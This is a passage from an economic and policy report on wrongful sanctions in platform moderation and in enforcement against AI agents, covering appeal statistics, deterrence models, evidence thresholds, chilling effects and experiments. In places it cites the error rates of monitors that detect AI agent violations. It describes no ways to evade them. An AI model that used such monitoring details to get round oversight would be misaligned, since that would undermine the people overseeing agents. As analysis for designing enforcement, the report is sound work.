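Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that successful appeals give a minimum number of wrongful removals, but cannot be used to estimate the total. All three work at Meta, and their paper is theoretical, with no data. If a platform reverses 47,000 removals because they broke its own standard, it made at least 47,000 mistakes. When few people appeal, the minimum is still correct but less informative.

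To allow for reversals that were not real admissions of error, Agarwal and colleagues discount the count:

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals

Here ε is the largest share of reversals that might not be genuine. In their example, a platform removes 1,000,000 items, promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000. The promise allows 30,000 wrongful removals, which is about 64% of 47,000, so the platform has broken it unless more than 36% of the reversals were not genuine. If every reversal is counted as genuine, the total passes 30,000 once about 64% of the eventual reversals have arrived, so nobody has to wait for every appeal.

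The method depends on matching each reversal to a removal in the same group, which is easy to get wrong with TikTok's figures. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", which leaves 2.4% wrong. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last three months of that year and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%. The two rates aren't comparable, so the higher one doesn't show that TikTok understated its errors. It includes other countries and removals by people, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter. Google warns of the same mismatch in YouTube's counts.

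A low count of reversals doesn't show that a platform makes few wrongful removals, because the platform could lower the count by rejecting more appeals without correcting any mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report "no contradiction detected" when the count is low, and to disclose when too few removals were open to appeal for the check to find a problem.

They also reject comparing the reversals with the platform's own audit as an improvement, because this would test the measurements rather than the moderation. An audit of a random sample gives a range for the total number of wrongful removals. Genuine reversals can never outnumber wrongful removals, so if the range is right, they cannot exceed the top of it, however bad the moderation is. If recorded reversals do exceed it, either the audit's range has missed the true number or the appeal records are faulty.

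### What a platform would have to publish

Besides appeal counts, the DSA already requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation and explain how they calculated them. Recall is the true positive rate, t. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define what a platform should calculate accuracy from. A platform may review a random sample, or it may count every decision as correct unless someone successfully appealed it. In the second case, it can raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

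The published figures are themselves a clue to how platforms calculated them. If all three describe one set of cases, they fix the share of those cases that were violations:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − t) + t(1 − precision) / precision)

The top line is the number of errors per case. The bottom line is the number of errors per violation, made up of misses and wrongful flags. Applying the formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected gives strikingly different results:

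| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% |

Facebook's 100% accuracy is rounded and means very little, because a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate when violations are 1% of posts. TikTok removes only about 0.5% of uploads, so a set with 96% violations cannot represent its normal traffic and probably consists of posts TikTok already suspected. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions, though they might be averages across countries. YouTube gave ranges instead of single values, and its recall is so low that the figure may measure something other than the share of violations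 caught. The platforms should not be ranked by their precision figures, though those figures may still be right.

To reveal its true f, a platform would draw two random samples, one from the actions its detector flagged and one from those it let through. Reviewers would judge both without knowing which was which, and the platform would then scale up the results to its full traffic. In this report's first example, reviewers would find that about 68% of the sampled flags were wrong and nearly all the sampled passes were correct. Scaling up to all 29,300 flags and 970,700 passes gives about 19,800 wrongful flags among 990,000 compliant actions, or f = 2%.

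Finding f this way is fairly easy, because it depends mostly on the flagged sample. With 10,000 flags, the margin of error on a precision of 91% is about 0.6 percentage points. Finding t is much harder, because only 500 of the 970,700 passes are misses, and a random sample of 10,000 passes would contain about five. Even if the platform cares only about f, reviewers should see actions from both groups, because they may lean towards agreeing with the sanctions if they know that every case led to one.

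Meta already does part of this. Its staff label random samples of the content it acted against, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Two people may check the same item, with a third to break ties. The samples cover most, but not all, enforcement actions under its main content rules. Meta also samples content more widely to estimate how common violations are, so it has much of what it would need to calculate f for each rule, but it doesn't publish that figure.

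Even with a good sample, an estimate depends on how reviewers label the content. On Instagram, the measured share of adult nudity and sexual content rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If such changes can raise an estimate by about half, an outside auditor would need to see the reviewers' instructions as well as the results.

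Agarwal and colleagues would also require a platform to announce a limit on errors in advance, because at present it only has to disclose what happened. The platform might set the limit too high to ever exceed, so they suggest making it publish the target its own managers use.

An AI provider could estimate how many of its bans were mistaken by reviewing a random sample. If 1% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were mistaken, 114,000 accounts would have lost access wrongly, nearly three times the number it restored on appeal. A blind review of 5,000 random bans would show whether the true share was nearer 1% or 5%, provided Anthropic had kept enough of each account's record for a reviewer to judge it. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also have to publish how many accounts its detectors examined and left alone.

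## Do wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence?

Wrongful sanctions usually weaken deterrence. An operator whose agent breaks a rule risks a sanction, but if the detector makes mistakes, so does an operator whose agent obeys the rule. Deterrence comes from the difference between these two risks, which most wrongful sanctions reduce.

### What an operator gains by complying

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treats law enforcement as a choice about how much to spend on catching offenders and how heavily to punish them. In his model, people break a rule when they gain more from doing so than they expect to lose through punishment. With an inspection rate a, a true positive rate t and a sanction of size S, the expected sanction for a violation is atS. If there are no wrongful flags, an operator who would gain b from a violation complies as long as b is no larger than atS.

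With a false positive rate f, an operator who complies still expects to lose afS. Breaking the rule therefore adds only atS − afS to the expected loss, and the operator complies if:

b ≤ a(t − f)S

For example, suppose b = 10, a = 0.2, t = 0.9 and S = 100. When f = 0.1, the right-hand side is 16 and the operator complies. When f = 0.5, it is 8 and the operator breaks the rule, even though the detection rate and the sanction are unchanged. The operator stops complying once f rises above 0.4.

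Economists usually credit a 1986 article by Ivan Png with extending Becker's model to include mistakes. According to *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012), Png argued that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence exactly as much as letting the guilty go. The result became standard, and *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey for an economics dictionary, includes mistakes among the main extensions of the basic theory.

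Raising the false positive rate f by one percentage point weakens deterrence as much as lowering the detection rate t by one point, even though the numbers of added mistakes can differ greatly. If a platform inspects 1,000,000 actions and 1% are violations, the change in f adds 9,900 wrongful flags, while the change in t adds only 100 misses. A detector can therefore deter well even if most of its flags are wrong. With t = 95% and f = 2%, only about 32% of flags are correct at that base rate, but t − f is 93 points out of a possible 100.

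The same calculation changes how some of the detectors tested on agents compare. On the MCPHunt records, GLM-5.2 had higher precision than JEV, but its t − f was 29 points, against 52 for JEV. A platform using GLM-5.2 would therefore need a sanction about 1.8 times as large as one using JEV to deter the same violation. For Anthropic's coding agent, the reasoning step that removed most wrongful blocks lowered t − f only from about 85 points to 83, so if the measured rates hold, it barely weakened deterrence.

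A more accurate detector can both raise t and lower f. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, studied why accuracy is valuable and how it affects the best probability and size of sanctions. In the condition above, doubling t − f lets the platform halve either the sanction or the inspection rate without losing deterrence. Baker and Malani add that accuracy costs money, so even courts should not aim for perfect accuracy.

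The condition assumes that operators know the error rates. In practice they see sanctions, and perhaps some complaints, but rarely learn which sanctions were correct. Garoupa and Rizzolli mention the economist Isaac Ehrlich's suggestion that punishing an innocent person can increase deterrence if onlookers think the person was guilty. A platform that hides its mistakes might get this benefit until operators shared their experiences, and they might then overestimate f instead.

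### Punishing the wrong agent

In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, Lando (2006) objects that the standard argument overlooks the difference between mistakes about the act and mistakes about identity. If a speed camera measures a lawful driver's speed wrongly, the police make a mistake about the act. If it measures a speeding driver's speed correctly but misreads the number plate, they make a mistake about identity and fine someone else.

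A careful driver and a speeding driver are equally likely to be fined because a camera misread someone else's number plate. Let t be the chance of a sanction for one's own violation, q the chance of a sanction for someone else's, and S the size of the sanction. A violator expects to lose (t + q)S and a compliant person expects to lose qS. The difference is tS, so q has no direct effect on deterrence.

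Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that every mistake about identity also leaves a guilty person unpunished. In their example, an offender has a 50% chance of a $50 fine, so the expected fine is $25. If mistakes about the act give innocent people a 10% chance of the same fine, their expected fine is $5, so offending adds only $20. If the mistakes are about identity, the 10% risk applies to everyone and cancels out, as Lando says. But Garoupa and Rizzolli argue that the real offenders go free in those cases, which might reduce the chance of a correct conviction from 50% to 40%. Offending would then again add only $20 to the expected fine.

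The reply depends on whether the enforcer would otherwise have caught the real offender. Half of the offenders in the example already escape, so the police could blame innocent people for some of those unsolved crimes without freeing anyone they would have caught. Lando had considered this effect and thought it was small. He supposed that 10% of offences ended in the conviction of the wrong person, and that clearing that person would lead the police to the real offender 30% of the time. Preventing every such conviction would then raise an offender's chance of punishment by only three percentage points. Garoupa and Rizzolli's model in effect replaces the 30% with 100%. Neither figure comes from data, but Lando's seems closer to the likely rate on a platform that rarely investigates individual cases.

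However, Lando's result fails for a different reason when the sanction is removal. A platform can't remove the same account twice, and Garoupa and Rizzolli point out in a footnote that all the errors reduce deterrence if people convicted of their own crime cannot also be convicted of someone else's. With a 50% chance of removal for one's own violation and a 10% chance of removal for someone else's, a violator's risk is 55% instead of 60%. The compliant operator's risk is still 10%, so the difference falls from 50 points to 45.

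Detectors of agent violations mostly make mistakes about the act. They usually examine the agent's own action and misjudge whether it was harmful or unauthorized, so Png's result applies. Mistakes about identity are more likely when several agents share an account or someone steals an operator's access key. If an attacker hijacks an agent, the platform may identify the agent correctly but punish an operator who wanted no violation. Such a sanction does little to deter operators from deliberate violations, though it may encourage them to secure their agents.

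### When operators can choose how careful to be

So far we have assumed that the operator can only comply or violate. Lando points out that people can often lower their risk of being wrongly sanctioned by staying further from the limit. He cites work by Steven Shavell, and by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, which found that moderate uncertainty tends to make people more careful than the rule requires, while very large uncertainty can make them less careful.

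For example, suppose a platform limits agents to 100 page requests a minute, inspects every agent and imposes a $100 sanction if the measured speed is over the limit. An operator earns $0.50 for each request per minute, and its agent can make up to 200. The measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the true speed. If the standard deviation is 10 requests, slowing from 100 to 80 costs the operator $10 but cuts the expected sanction from $50 to about $2, and the operator does best at about 80. If the standard deviation is 100, the same slowdown cuts the expected sanction by only $8, which is less than the $10 the operator loses by slowing down, and the operator does best at the full 200.

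Moderate errors can therefore prevent violations that a simple yes-or-no model predicts would occur, but they also prevent some lawful requests. Errors have this effect only if the operator knows what affects the score. An operator can slow an agent down, but may not know how to make a purchase look less suspicious to a language-model judge.

### The threshold that deters best

If the sanction and the inspection rate are fixed, the evidence threshold that deters best is the one that maximizes t − f. Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana (2020) derive this in *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error* by considering an enforcer who accepts slightly weaker evidence. The enforcer then punishes more violators, which raises t, and more compliant people, which raises f. Deterrence improves if t rises by more than f, which happens when evidence of that strength is more common among violators than among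 compliant people. The enforcer should stop lowering the threshold when such evidence is equally common in both groups.

Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 0 for compliant actions and on 2 for violations. The two curves cross at a score of 1, so a threshold of 1 deters best. At that threshold, the detector flags t = 84% of violations and f = 16% of compliant actions.

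A platform might instead choose the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes. If 1% of actions are violations, there are 99 compliant actions for every violation, so the platform should flag an action only if its score is at least 99 times as likely for a violation as for a compliant action. For these curves, that ratio at a score x is e^(2x − 2), so the threshold is 1 + ln(99)/2, or about 3.3.

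The table gives the results for 1,000,000 inspected actions at these thresholds and at two in between. The last column shows the sanction needed to deter a violation worth 10 when the platform inspects 20% of actions.

| Threshold | t | f | t − f | Wrongful flags | Misses | Precision | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 68% | 157,000 | 1,590 | 5% | 73 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 6.7% | 62% | 66,100 | 3,090 | 9% | 80 |
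| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 48% | 22,500 | 5,000 | 18% | 105 |
| 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 10% | 480 | 9,030 | 67% | 517 |

The sanction must be about seven times as large at the threshold that minimises mistakes as at the threshold that deters best. The platform would still make about 9,500 mistakes at the mistake-minimising threshold, barely fewer than the 10,000 it would make by never flagging anything. When violations are rare, a platform that tries only to minimise mistakes will nearly give up enforcement.

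The platform would also be treating the 1% base rate as fixed, although the rate depends partly on the threshold. If weak enforcement led operators to break the rule more often and violations rose to 10% of actions, the threshold with the fewest mistakes would drop to about 2.1, so the platform would have to become stricter with agents because it had failed to deter them earlier.

Demougin and Fluet (2005), in *Deterrence versus Judicial Error*, make a similar distinction about courts. They argue that the common-law standard of proof may give people the strongest incentive to behave well, but that it does not minimise expected error, contrary to what legal writers usually claim. Kaplow (2024) explains why the two aims are easy to confuse. In a trial, people usually ask how likely the defendant is to be guilty, given the evidence. A likelihood ratio instead compares how likely the evidence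 would be if the defendant were guilty with how likely it would be otherwise. In the example, a score of 1 is equally likely from a violation and from a compliant action, so it is not evidence either way. An action with that score still has only a 1% chance of being a violation, but the platform would sanction it under the threshold that deters best.

Few operators would accept a platform that did this, and the platform doesn't need to. Moving the threshold from 1 to 1.5 removes 58% of the wrongful flags and reduces t − f by only about 8%. Near its peak, t − f changes slowly, so a somewhat stricter threshold spares many compliant agents with little loss of deterrence. Going much further weakens deterrence more. The leak monitor in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* had t − f of about 76 points at its looser threshold and 21 at its stricter one, so a platform that relied on the stricter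 one would need a sanction nearly four times as large for the same deterrence.

If the platform can raise the sanction that much, compliant operators may still be better off. In the table, their expected loss per action falls from 2.3 to 0.05 as the threshold rises from 1 to 3.3, even though the sanction rises to 517. But operators may not respond to rare, heavy sanctions as the formula predicts, and many platforms cannot take more from an operator than its account.

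A better detector can produce more wrongful flags. Mungan and colleagues show that when an enforcer adjusts its standard of proof to take advantage of better evidence, one kind of error can rise while the other falls. Suppose an improved detector moves the centre of the violations' scores from 2 to 3. The threshold with the fewest mistakes drops to about 3.0, and the detector catches 49% of violations instead of 10%. Deterrence becomes about five times as strong, but f, the share of compliant agents wrongly flagged, rises from 0.05% to 0.12%.

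### When one flag removes an agent

These examples treat each action separately. If a single flag can end an agent's work on the platform, an agent that takes many actions has much less reason to comply, because it may lose its account by mistake anyway.

Suppose that an agent takes n actions, that any flag removes it for good, and that its flags are independent. One violation among those actions raises its total risk of removal by:

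(1 − af)^(n − 1) × a(t − f)

The first part is the chance that the agent is not wrongly removed for any of its other n − 1 actions. The second part is the familiar difference for a single action.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions on a platform that inspects all of them. With t = 95% and f = 2%, one violation raises its risk of removal from 86.7% to 99.3%, an increase of about 13 percentage points, even though t − f is 93 points. With a stricter threshold that gives t = 70% and f = 0.2%, one violation raises the risk from 18% to 75%, an increase of 57 points. The stricter threshold therefore deters more than four times as well over 100 actions, although it would deter less if the agent took only one, because its t − f is about 70 points.

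In the example with normal scores, the best threshold for an agent with 100 actions rises from 1 to about 2.65. At a threshold of 1, almost every compliant agent would lose its account before finishing, so agents would gain nothing by complying. The effect would be somewhat weaker if flags were clustered, but when a platform removes an agent for one flag, false positives still weaken deterrence far more than Png's equal weighting suggests, especially if the agent is very active.

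### Other reasons to be stricter about evidence

Some sanctions also deter less if people stop believing that those sanctioned are guilty. Mungan (2017) argues in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful, because a smaller proportion of the people who have one are guilty. The same could happen to a marketplace's public list of sanctioned agents. If customers know that only 5% of the listed agents broke a rule, they have little reason to avoid an agent because it is on the list.

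Suppose that an agent loses business in proportion to the precision of the flags. With the normal scores above and a 1% base rate, a rough calculation suggests that the threshold that deters best rises from 1 to about 2.5. Deffains and Fluet (2012) similarly find that when people also care about their reputations, courts best encourage them to take care by using a stricter standard of proof than preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard.

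Maximizing deterrence also does not always maximize welfare. In the model by Mungan and colleagues, where every crime does more harm than the offender gains, it does so only if sanctions just transfer money from one person to another. If punishment destroys something of value, the best policy accepts somewhat more crime in order to punish fewer innocent people. This case is more relevant to platforms, because suspending an agent destroys the work it would have done. The risk of a mistaken sanction also discourages harmless activity, and *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) includes this effect in its account of how strong evidence should be.

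An enforcer can restore some of the lost deterrence by compensating those it has wrongly sanctioned. Fon and Schäfer (2007), in *State Liability for Wrongful Conviction*, find that state compensation for wrongful convictions deters some people from crime because it makes obeying the law more worthwhile. They also warn that compensation may distort judges' behavior.

Appeals can have the same effect on a platform if they restore what the operator lost. In the first example, the sanction stopped deterring a violation worth 10 when f reached 50%, because the right-hand side had fallen to 8. If every sanctioned operator appeals, and reviewers reverse 90% of wrongful sanctions and 25% of correct ones, t falls to 67.5% and f to 5%. The right-hand side then rises to 12.5, which is enough to deter the violation. In practice, many operators would not appeal, and getting an account back weeks later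 does not make up for the work lost in the meantime.

### What happens in experiments with people

These predictions are hard to test with crime statistics, because a rise in convictions may mean more crime, better policing or more mistakes. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, therefore controlled the error rates in a laboratory game with 192 students in Milan. A player usually started with €10 and could steal another €10 from a partner. A thief who was caught paid a €10 fine but kept the stolen money, and in some versions an honest player could also be fined.

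In the first study, 48 students made decisions under several sets of error rates. When the system made no mistakes, stealing brought no profit and 29% stole. When thieves escaped half the time, 81% stole. When thieves never escaped but honest players paid the fine half the time, 87% stole. When both errors occurred 25% of the time, 77% stole. In each version with errors, stealing was worth €5 more on average than staying honest, so the formula correctly predicted weaker deterrence.

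Wrongful fines seemed to weaken deterrence slightly more than missed thefts did, so Rizzolli and Stanca ran a second study with 144 new students, each of whom made one decision. They also varied how much money players started with.

| Error | Starting money | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves escape half of the time | €10 | 75% |
| Honest players pay the fine half of the time | €10 | 92% |
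| Thieves escape half of the time | €0 | 94% |
| Honest players pay the fine half of the time | €20 | 78% |

With the same €10 start, wrongful fines led to clearly more theft than missed thefts did. But the order reverses in the last two rows, which suggests that players were reacting to what they stood to lose. In the second and third rows, players who stayed honest either risked ending up with nothing or were certain to. In the first and fourth rows, the choice affected only whether they had €10 or €20. Most people value their first €10 more than their second, and Rizzolli and Stanca found no sign of an aversion to wrongful fines beyond this.

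Wrongful sanctions should weaken deterrence most among operators with few alternatives. A developer whose income depends on one account has more to fear from a wrongful sanction than a company with thousands of agents, and gains less from following the rules if they may be sanctioned anyway.

*Judicial error and cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2016) found that punishing the innocent and failing to punish the guilty do about equal damage to cooperation. The study had 390 economics students in Copenhagen play in groups of five. Each student received 20 points and could keep them or contribute them to a shared fund, which paid every member 0.3 points for each point contributed. Students therefore earned more individually by keeping their points, even though contributing them earned more for the group.

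Without sanctions, students contributed 24% of their points. Markussen and colleagues then introduced a fine on every point a student kept. A fine of 0.8 made contributing the more profitable choice, and contributions rose to 86%. A fine of 0.6 did not, but contributions still roughly doubled from 24%, which suggests that the students were not responding only to money.

The next phase had a 25% or 50% chance of an error, which in one decision imposed the full fine even on someone who had contributed everything, and in the other cancelled the fine even for someone who had kept everything. Contributions fell by 23% to 42%. The two errors had nearly the same effect except with the larger fine and a 50% error rate, when students contributed 1.7 points less under wrongful fines than under wrongly cancelled ones. The errors also reduced contributions when the fine was already too small to make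 contributing profitable, which a model of purely self-interested people does not predict. No control group repeated the game without errors, so some of the fall may reflect repetition.

The students thought wrongful fines were less fair than missed ones. When asked what others in their session would say, 58% chose "unfair" or "very unfair" for a wrongful fine, compared with 45% for a missed one. They also paid to avoid wrongful fines, but no more than they could expect to save. When the error rate doubled, so did the expected saving, but the amount they would pay rose by only about 14%. If operators are equally insensitive to error rates, a platform that halves its false positives may get less extra compliance than the formula predicts.

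In almost every version with errors, students earned less than they had at the start, when there were no sanctions. The fines destroyed points, and the extra contributions no longer made up for the loss. However, the error rates of 25% or 50% were far above the false positive rate of Anthropic's two-step check, though GPT-5.4's rate on the ATBench records is within that range. The students also knew the exact error rates, which operators of agents almost never know.

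A computer imposed the fines in both experiments. In an earlier experiment by Eric Dickson, Sanford Gordon and Gregory Huber, which Markussen and colleagues summarise, a participant decided whom to punish using unreliable information. Contributions fell faster when the information could make cooperative people look guilty than when it could make guilty people look cooperative. This happened because participants who knew they might be punishing the innocent punished less often. If a platform's staff stop trusting its flags and ignore them, real violators will benefit too.

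## When do wrongful sanctions drive out legitimate activity?

The students in those experiments had to keep playing, but an operator can usually leave. It can move its agents to another platform or give up the task. Suppose a compliant action is worth v to its operator. The expected cost of a wrongful sanction is afS, so the operator does better to stay away when:

afS > v

With a = 0.2, f = 2% and S = 100, each compliant action carries an expected sanction of 0.40. An operator that earns 5 per action will hardly notice, but one that earns 0.30 will leave. Wrongful sanctions therefore first drive out the activity that earns operators the least, although other people may value it highly. A volunteer who runs a free agent that describes images to blind users may earn nothing from it, so even a small risk of losing an account could be enough to make them stop.

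### Choosing a threshold when people can stay away

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, works out how strong the evidence should be when punishment can discourage useful activity. Some people have a chance to do something harmful, and others have a chance to do something benign that looks similar. Each person acts only if the private benefit exceeds the expected sanction. If a court accepts slightly weaker evidence, the expected sanction rises for both groups, which deters some harmful acts and chills some benign ones. The change is worthwhile if the first of these is larger than the second:

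deterrence benefit = rise in the expected sanction for harmful acts × concentration of harmful acts at the margin × (harm − private benefit)

chilling cost = rise in the expected sanction for benign acts × concentration of benign acts at the margin × private benefit

The concentration is the number of acts whose private benefit is close to the current expected sanction. People who expect to gain much more than the sanction will act anyway, and those who expect to gain much less have already stopped.

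In Kaplow's example, the weaker standard raises the expected sanction for a harmful act from 100 to 110. It deters acts worth about 105 to the people who would have committed them. If each act does 300 of harm, deterring one produces a net gain of about 195. The same change raises the expected sanction for a benign act from 10 to 12 and chills acts worth about 11 each, so deterring one harmful act offsets the loss of nearly 18 benign ones. If the expected sanction for benign acts had risen from 60 to 62 instead, each chilled act would have been worth about 61, and deterring one harmful act would offset the loss of only about three benign ones.

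In the previous section, an operator that decided against a violation carried on with lawful work on the same platform and could still be wrongly flagged, so the best threshold for deterrence maximised t − f. In Kaplow's basic model, a would-be violator who is deterred does nothing and faces no risk of a sanction, so deterrence depends on atS alone. A lower threshold always raises t, so an enforcer that cared only about deterrence would flag everything. The reason to flag less is that wrongful sanctions discourage legitimate activity. The abstract of *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (Kaplow, 2011) describes the results as "strikingly different" from those of models in which people choose only whether to commit a harmful act.

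The detector scores from the previous section, centred on 0 for compliant actions and 2 for violations, can be used to show how much the answer varies. Suppose a platform inspects 20% of actions and imposes a fine of 100. Operators could take 990,000 compliant actions, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and 10,000 violations, with values spread evenly between 0 and 20. These figures are invented, and the fines are transfers that destroy no value.

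| Harm per violation | Best threshold | Violations deterred | Compliant actions chilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.9 | 54% | 6% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 68% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 87% | 38% |

The threshold that maximises t − f is 1 in every row, because it doesn't depend on harm. For the two milder violations, it would drive away about 32% of lawful activity, which is far too much. For the worst violation, it is slightly too cautious about sanctioning. The 38% of lawful actions chilled in the last row make up only about 15% of the value, because they are the ones operators value least.

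Kaplow also shows that requiring stronger evidence can increase the number of wrongful sanctions, because people who had stayed away come back and some of them get flagged. In the example above, a very low threshold with f = 40% would chill 80% of compliant actions, and the platform would wrongly flag 15,840 of the rest. If the platform raised the threshold until f was 25%, half of the compliant actions would go ahead and it would wrongly flag 24,750 of those. Every operator would face a lower risk of a wrongful flag, but the total number of wrongful flags would rise by over 50%. A platform that has driven away most of its lawful users may therefore receive fewer complaints than one that treats them better.

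### When better evidence makes chilling worse

A more accurate detector normally deters less legitimate activity, because the false-positive rate f falls. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, found that this can fail when people know something the enforcer cannot check.

In their model, someone decides whether to start a risky project after seeing two pieces of evidence, only one of which a court can check later. Unbiased people want only projects likely to succeed, while biased people want every project. If a project fails, the court uses the evidence it can check to try to punish the biased. An agent's operator could be in the same position if a customer had approved an unusual payment by phone and the platform's logs showed only the payment.

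For example, suppose that half of all projects are good and the private evidence is right 80% of the time. An unbiased person gains 1 from a success and loses 1 from a failure, while a biased person gains 1 either way. For simplicity, suppose also that the court always fines people whose projects fail after the checkable evidence was unfavourable.

If the checkable evidence is right 60% of the time, a project that looks bad on that evidence but good on the private evidence succeeds 73% of the time. An unbiased person will start such a project if the fine is below about 1.67. A fine of at least 1.17 stops biased people from starting projects that look bad on both kinds of evidence. Any fine between these two figures therefore stops those projects without deterring unbiased people from projects that look bad only on the checkable evidence.

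Now suppose the checkable evidence improves and is right 75% of the time. The disputed project still succeeds 57% of the time and is worth starting, but an unbiased person will now start it only if the fine is below 0.33. Deterring the biased people still takes a fine of at least 1.08. No fine meets both conditions, so the lawmaker must give up either some good projects or some deterrence. Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that better checkable evidence can make decisions worse overall for this reason, whereas better private evidence always improves them.

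### How much auditing honest applicants will tolerate

Raman Ebrahimi and Massimo Franceschetti's model in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* gives the exact levels of auditing at which cheats and honest applicants leave. A firm scores applicants and accepts those who reach a bar. Someone below the bar can improve honestly, fake some information or give up. In one example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2, and getting caught costs another 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

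Ebrahimi and Franceschetti then simplify the model to study wrongful flags. A share q of applicants are qualified and apply honestly. The rest are unqualified and can only fake their way in or stay out. The other symbols are:

- u is the value of acceptance, where rejection or staying out is worth 0.
- c is the cost of faking.
- Δ is the difference between being accepted and being caught. It includes the lost acceptance and any further penalty, so it corresponds to S.
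- p is the chance that the audit catches a fake, which is a·t in the notation used so far.
- α is an honest applicant's chance of a flag divided by a faker's, which is f/t. An honest applicant's chance of a wrongful flag is therefore αp, or a·f.

A faker expects to gain u − c − pΔ. Faking stops being worthwhile when this reaches zero, at an audit level of:

p_g = (u − c)/Δ

An honest applicant expects to gain u − αpΔ, and leaves when the audit level rises above:

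p_q = u/(αΔ)

At that level, afΔ = u, which is the participation condition from the start of this section. Honest applicants tolerate more auditing than fakers (p_q > p_g) because the audit flags them less often and they don't pay for a fake.

Accuracy, A, is the share of people for whom the outcome is right: a qualified applicant gets in, or an unqualified one gets caught or stays out. It has a different formula in each of three ranges:

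- below p_g, where fakers apply, A = q(1 − αp) + (1 − q)p
- from p_g to p_q, where only honest people apply, A = q(1 − αp) + (1 − q)
- above p_q, where nobody applies, A = 1 − q

When u = 1, c = 0.2, Δ = 2, α = 0.6 and q = 0.5, applicants stop faking at p_g = 0.4, and honest applicants leave above p_q ≈ 0.83.

| Audit level p | Who applies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | 0.50 |
| Just below 0.4 | Everyone | 0.58 |
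| 0.4 | Honest applicants | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | Honest applicants | 0.76 |
| Above 0.83 | Nobody | 0.50 |

Proposition 9.1 in the paper states that accuracy is highest at exactly p_g. The result needs one condition, that accuracy at p_g beats accuracy with no audits at all:

1 − qαp_g > q

In the example, auditing at p_g raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.88. But if 95% of applicants were honest, it would lower accuracy from 0.95 to 0.77. With a detector this crude, auditing improves accuracy only if at least 19% of applicants are unqualified. With t = 95% and f = 2%, that threshold drops to about 0.8%. The accuracy measure gives missed violations and wrongful flags equal weight. Unless a missed violation does much more damage than a wrongful flag, a platform where violations are rare could do better by leaving a crude detector switched off.

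The formula for p_g doesn't contain α, so wrongful flags in this model chill honest applicants without weakening deterrence. This is because a faker's alternative, as in Kaplow's model, is to stay out, where they can't be audited. Whether this holds on a real platform depends on what violators would otherwise do. A spammer would probably go elsewhere, so the platform's false positives hardly affect the spammer's choice. A company that would otherwise use the same agent lawfully has to consider them, and the condition in the previous section applies to it. Kaplow adds that when the same people can choose between harm, benign activity and nothing, both deterrence and chilling matter more, because someone deterred from harm may do something useful instead and someone chilled from benign activity may turn to harm.

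In this model, only a poor detector drives out every honest applicant. Since p cannot exceed 1, honest applicants leave at Δ = 2 only if α is above 0.5. On the ATBench records, GPT-5.4 had an α of about 0.46. But α can be much higher for a whole account than for a single action. In the earlier example where one flag removes an agent for good, α is 0.02 for a single action but 0.87 for an account that takes 100 actions, which would keep away an honest operator with twice as much to lose as to gain.

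### What people did after automated removals

Studies of social media show how people behave after a sanction. The most detailed study of automated removals, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), analysed 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one score, and above a higher score it deleted them and warned the user. Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold should be much alike, so comparing how the users behaved afterwards comes close to a randomised experiment.

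For users with no recent violations, deletion had these effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Period after deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

Over a week, users just below the threshold made an average of about 13 comments each, of which Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 comments per user. Relative to these averages, deletion reduced commenting by about a third and rule-breaking by about half. Rule-breaking fell partly because people commented less, but removals per comment also fell by roughly a quarter.

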